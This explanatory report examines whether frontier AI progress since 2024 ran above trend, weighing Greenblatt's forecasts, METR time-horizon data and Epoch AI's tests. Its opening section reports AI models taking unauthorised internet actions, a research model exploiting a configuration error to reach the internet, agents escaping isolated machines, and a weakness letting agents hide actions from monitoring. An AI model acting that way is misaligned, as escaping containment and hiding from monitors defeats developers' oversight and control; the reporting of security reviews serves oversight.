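Anthropic announced its own pause at the end of August, after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a temporary halt to some RL. The pause covered higher-risk RL environments and some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month* (UA.News). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had previously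 said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports a separate delay, disclosed in Anthropic's filing to go public. The company put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of its models' weights. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

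OpenAI paused RL training of its frontier models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated machines and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

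These pauses were too short to affect the trend much. OpenAI's two stoppages total 25 days. Even if all progress had stopped for that long, a trend of 14 ECI points a year would lose only about one point, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would be about 13% shorter. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The longer hold on OpenAI's largest RL run and Anthropic's delay in pretraining could matter more, but only if they delayed the models that would have set the next records.

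A single pause would appear in the data as a flat stretch, after which progress would continue at its old rate, a few weeks behind schedule. Only repeated pauses would lower the rate. For example, a company that stopped all its research for one month in every six would progress about 17% more slowly.

More pauses seem quite possible. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

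The restrictions may also last longer than the pauses. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI barred internet access before it resumed training. If that rule stays, its models can't practise on live websites during RL, and OpenAI will depend more on realistic, secure copies of them. A good environment now has to contain the model as well as train it, so the people who check environments have more to do.

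## Has progress since 2024 run above trend, and did environments cause it?

Enough time has passed to compare some of these forecasts with what happened. Greenblatt's are the most useful because he gave dates and figures and later explained why he changed them.

### Greenblatt's changing forecasts

Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short of it. In his post for Redwood Research that month, he forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

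In April 2026, he raised that estimate to a little under 30%. He had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, partly because he thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in RL. He now expected it to be much faster.

His April post for Redwood Research gives several reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both far exceeded his expectations. That could have been ordinary variation, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again. He expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and to get large returns from it. He also found that better scaffolding helped more on very large tasks than he had thought. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its notes and starts other copies of it.

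He was most clearly wrong about large software projects that need few new ideas and that a model can check with little effort. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. He had set models to work on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs rivalled a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

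### Why long software projects can be easier than they look

Greenblatt thinks a task being easy to check helps in two ways. A company can easily train a model on it, and the model can test its own work during a new task and fix what fails. He suspects that self-checking makes the larger difference. Models do much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only the company can easily check, even though the company can train on both. If he is right, much of the 20-fold gap comes from models checking their own work during a task, and training in environments explains less of it.

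Long projects are also easier to split up, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long project usually has parts that different people can build at the same time, such as an online shop's checkout page and its stock list. METR tries to avoid counting such work as one long task. For example, it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

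Suppose a project consists of 20 independent pieces that would each take a person a day, and a model gets each piece right half the time. If it has no way to find its mistakes, its chance of completing the whole project is about one in a million. If tests show which pieces failed and the model can try each piece up to five times, it gets any given piece right with a probability of 96.9%, and all 20 with a probability of

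0.969²⁰ ≈ 53%

The model's measured horizon on such projects would then be 20 days, even though its horizon on a single piece is one day.

Cotra doubts that this will work for every project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Greenblatt also mentions software that is hard to build in small steps, such as programs that run on many computers at once. For projects that do divide well, though, a horizon of months is a smaller advance than it sounds.

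### Was Greenblatt also wrong about environments?

In 2025, Greenblatt predicted how fast progress would be and, separately, that better environments would not push it above trend. In his April post, he withdrew only the forecast of the pace. Two of his main reasons for withdrawing it, more pretraining and better scaffolding, have little to do with environments. He also came to think RL works better than he had expected, because models succeeded on software tasks that can be checked, and RL depends on environments. But RL can work better than he expected without companies suddenly finding much better environments.

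His revision also weakens one of his supporting arguments. He had treated the fast progress of 2025 as partly a one-time gain, so his 170-day forecast assumed that the horizon would grow more slowly afterwards. If the fast pace continued instead, his baseline was too low, and progress could exceed his forecast without exceeding the trend of 2024 and 2025. We have to compare later models with several baselines to tell whether progress exceeded that trend or only his forecast.

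### What METR's measurements show

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR's estimated doubling time was about 196 days for a trend line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. With METR's older set of tasks, the estimate from 2024 was 109 days, so the choice of tasks alone changed it by about 20 days.

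Results from early 2026 changed the longer trends very little. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, using data to April 2026. Progress has clearly run above the line that METR fitted from 2019 in its first paper, but it is less clear whether it has also run above the faster, more recent ones.

#### Testing two forecasts against one model

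GPT-5 came out in early August 2025 with a time horizon of 214 minutes, according to METR's January figures. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, about 220 days later. If the horizon doubled every 170 days, as Greenblatt forecast, it should have reached

214 × 2^(220 ÷ 170) ≈ 525 minutes, or just under 9 hours.

If it doubled every 89 days, it should have reached

214 × 2^(220 ÷ 89) ≈ 1,190 minutes, or just under 20 hours.

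METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so it includes both predictions. The slower one is only just inside.

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its calculations, so the test needs a correction. Its curve-fitting program had penalised steep success-rate curves, which made every curve a little too shallow (METR, 2026). For strong models, a shallower curve reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length, so fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

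If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 171 minutes, the two predictions would become 7.0 and 15.8 hours. The slower prediction would then lie below the interval that METR published for Mythos Preview after the fix. GPT-5's actual correction was probably smaller, since the mistake inflated the results of the strongest models most. The fix would also lengthen the 89-day doubling time to perhaps 93 days, because it lowers the recent end of the line more than the rest. That would lower the faster prediction by about another hour.

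The corrected test is therefore modest evidence against 170-day doublings. GPT-5's horizon is uncertain, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes. Across that interval, the slower forecast ranges from 5 to 20 hours and the faster one from 11 to 44 hours. Some of this uncertainty cancels out, because GPT-5 and Mythos Preview attempted many of the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise both results. However, Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what METR could measure at the time.

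#### How much depends on the method

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

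In its March post, METR tried other reasonable ways of estimating the same model's horizon:

| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, corrected | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5.3 hours |

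Oddly, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls when METR counts the short tasks as solved. The model occasionally fails a trivial task, which flattens the fitted curve, so the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length.

The adjustment for task lengths corrects a different bias. METR estimates that four-fifths of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length, so the errors can be large. The longest guesses are likely to be overestimates, which makes a model that solves those tasks look stronger than it is. METR considers its adjustment very uncertain.

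The gap between private and public tasks comes mostly from a few machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR showed no sign that the model had memorised them.

Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 171 to 214 minutes, doubling every 170 days would have produced a horizon of 6.0 to 7.5 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, and doubling every 89 days would have produced one of 11.8 to 14.7 hours. METR's standard result therefore matches the faster forecast, while the results from private tasks or with adjusted task lengths match Greenblatt's slower one. The choice of tasks and task lengths made much less difference to GPT-5's horizon, so it changes the estimated growth between the two models. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the original METR paper's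 main authors had complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

#### The November update

METR published a new version of its measurements in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

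Astra came out in September 2026, about 392 days after GPT-5. That is long enough for the forecasts to differ much more. If we take a working week as 40 hours and start again from 171 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, the comparison looks like this:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's line from 2019 | 11 to 14 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast | 14 to 18 hours |
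| 131 days | METR's line from 2023 | 23 to 28 hours |
| 89 days | METR's line from 2024 | 60 to 76 hours |
| | Reported for Astra | about 40 hours |

On these figures, progress ran well above Greenblatt's forecast and somewhat above the line from 2023, but below the line from 2024. At 170 days per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived in spring 2027, so Astra was about seven or eight months early. The comparison is still rough, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and GPT-5 might score differently on them.

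Greenblatt's April post gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025. If the November figure is right, the horizon grew no faster in 2026 than in 2025. His forecast failed because the pace of 2025 continued.

Cotra's forecasts are consistent with this. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's collection at least once. In February, she wrote for Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast would then be far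 too low and her February guess slightly too high.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In the April 2026 study described earlier, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For the time horizon, it tested eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted them to models released before 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and repeated the process.

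Epoch AI also checked whether the outcome depended on which models it counted. It ran the test on record-setting models, on the largest companies' main numbered releases, and on two day-by-day versions of the record, and reached the same main conclusions each time. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best.

On the other three measures taken together, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. But several steepening curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that progress moved to a faster pace around 2024 and stayed there, while a steepening curve would mean that it is still speeding up.

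Epoch AI's later figure for the ECI, a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, supports a steady pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year equals about 2.8 doublings, or one roughly every 130 days. That is close to METR's line from 2023, although the conversion may have changed as models improved.

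Both measures suggest that progress sped up beyond its earlier trend around 2024 and has kept a fairly steady pace since. Both also rely heavily on self-contained tasks with clear answers, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work suggests that progress on messier work has been slower.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

The strongest evidence of a more recent trend break is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. After considering other evidence, METR put the true speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae. The low end of that range equals the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, which was 1.15 to 1.3 times according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

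The case for a lasting speedup depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi points out that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That reading is much harder to defend when the later internal models are included, because their scores kept rising at the faster rate. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

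According to Infobae, METR itself warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. The finding also covers only what METR calls well-specified tasks, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. On the other hand, METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

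A speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with the straight-line trend in the industry's best ECI scores. That trend tracks the best public model from any company, so it doesn't change when a company speeds up but remains behind the leader, or improves only models it hasn't released. If Anthropic releases models as strong as its internal ones and other companies speed up similarly, the industry's trend should become steeper too.

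### Which change was responsible?

Epoch AI notes that within the same few months of 2024, companies increased their use of inference compute and RL and began releasing models that reason in writing before they answer. Since then, companies have also bought many more environments and begun to rely on AI in their own research. Public evidence can separate the effects of some of these changes in some periods.

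AI assistance is the easiest cause to rule out for the first acceleration. Epoch AI dates that acceleration to 2024, and as late as February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. AI assistance is a much more plausible cause of whatever happened at Anthropic after October 2025.

Pretraining probably explains little of OpenAI's progress in 2025. In an August 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model. Yet its time horizon was 214 minutes, compared with 121 for o3, released less than four months earlier. If he is right, most of that gain came from work done after pretraining. The same reasoning doesn't apply to 2026, when Greenblatt expected a large increase in pretraining.

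Testers can isolate the effect of longer reasoning by giving two models the same number of tokens. When Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor this way, most of the newer model's gain on one set of maths problems disappeared. This shows that much of what training taught the model helps only when it can reason at length. It doesn't show that training contributed little, because models learned to use long reasoning well through RL.

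#### RL compute without a jump

If RL compute alone were responsible, a company that used far more of it should have pulled ahead. xAI came close to testing this with Grok 4, released in July 2025, which seems to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. METR originally estimated Grok 4's time horizon at 109 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was three months older, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which was a month newer.

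Grok 4 therefore performed about as well as one would expect of a good model from that month. xAI may have used its compute on poor tasks, as the argument for a jump assumes, but the result fits equally well with Ord's explanation that RL brings weak returns even with decent tasks. The comparison is also crude, because the models' intervals overlap widely and the companies differ in much more than RL. It is evidence against the idea that multiplying RL compute is enough, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of what was missing.

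METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration has a similar limitation. If the finding concerns only total training compute, a shift in compute from pretraining to RL could still have contributed to the acceleration.

#### What checkable tasks can and can't tell us

Progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer, which is the best public sign that RL environments mattered. METR's November results show the same pattern on new tasks. The models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Companies can't easily build an environment for either task because nobody has a quick and reliable way to grade the attempts.

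But Greenblatt's observation about self-checking offers another explanation. When a company can grade a task automatically, the model can often test its own work too, so better scaffolding and more attempts would help on the same tasks as better environments. WeirdML V2 can't distinguish between the two explanations because both predict slower progress on it. Its limits leave models little room for self-checking, and companies haven't focused RL on that kind of set-up.

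Models' judgement provides slightly better evidence. In the April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that judgement seems to improve mainly through pretraining or through RL in the field concerned, and that it carries over poorly between fields. If so, a much faster improvement in one field than pretraining could explain would suggest that training in environments had helped. But this is one user's impression, and nobody has yet published measurements of judgement across fields with different amounts of RL.

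#### Why the shares don't add up

Even complete data might not yield a single answer to how much of the progress environments caused. In the invented formula from the section on compute, the benefit of RL is proportional to √(compute × tasks). If a company quadruples both, the benefit rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If it quadruples only one, the benefit rises to 2, a gain of 1. Removing either the extra tasks or the extra compute would therefore eliminate two-thirds of the gain. The two shares add up to 133% because much of the gain requires both.

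AI assistance overlaps with the other causes in the same way. METR's best guess is that it accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. But if an engineer uses Claude to build twice as many good environments, the resulting gain comes from both AI assistance and environments. Environments could therefore have played a large part in the speed-up even if METR's estimate is right.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR considered other explanations for the speed-up and concluded that a hiring spree, a large body of new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. This is a good argument against a single large purchase of environments as the cause, but a weaker one against steady improvement in environments. A company that adds better environments every few months, and spends more on them each time, could keep up a faster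 pace for as long as its budget grows.

No public evidence separates the effects of better environments, more environments and more RL compute on a frontier model. The experiments with small models show that a model can learn more from better tasks with a similar amount of training, but they don't show how much better tasks contributed to Astra or Mythos Preview. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies presumably have better information, since they can train a model with and without a set of environments and compare the results.

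METR may have come closest to answering this question as an outsider. Anthropic gave it figures on pretraining, RL and the training compute used in each area, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He also says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to tell exactly how much.
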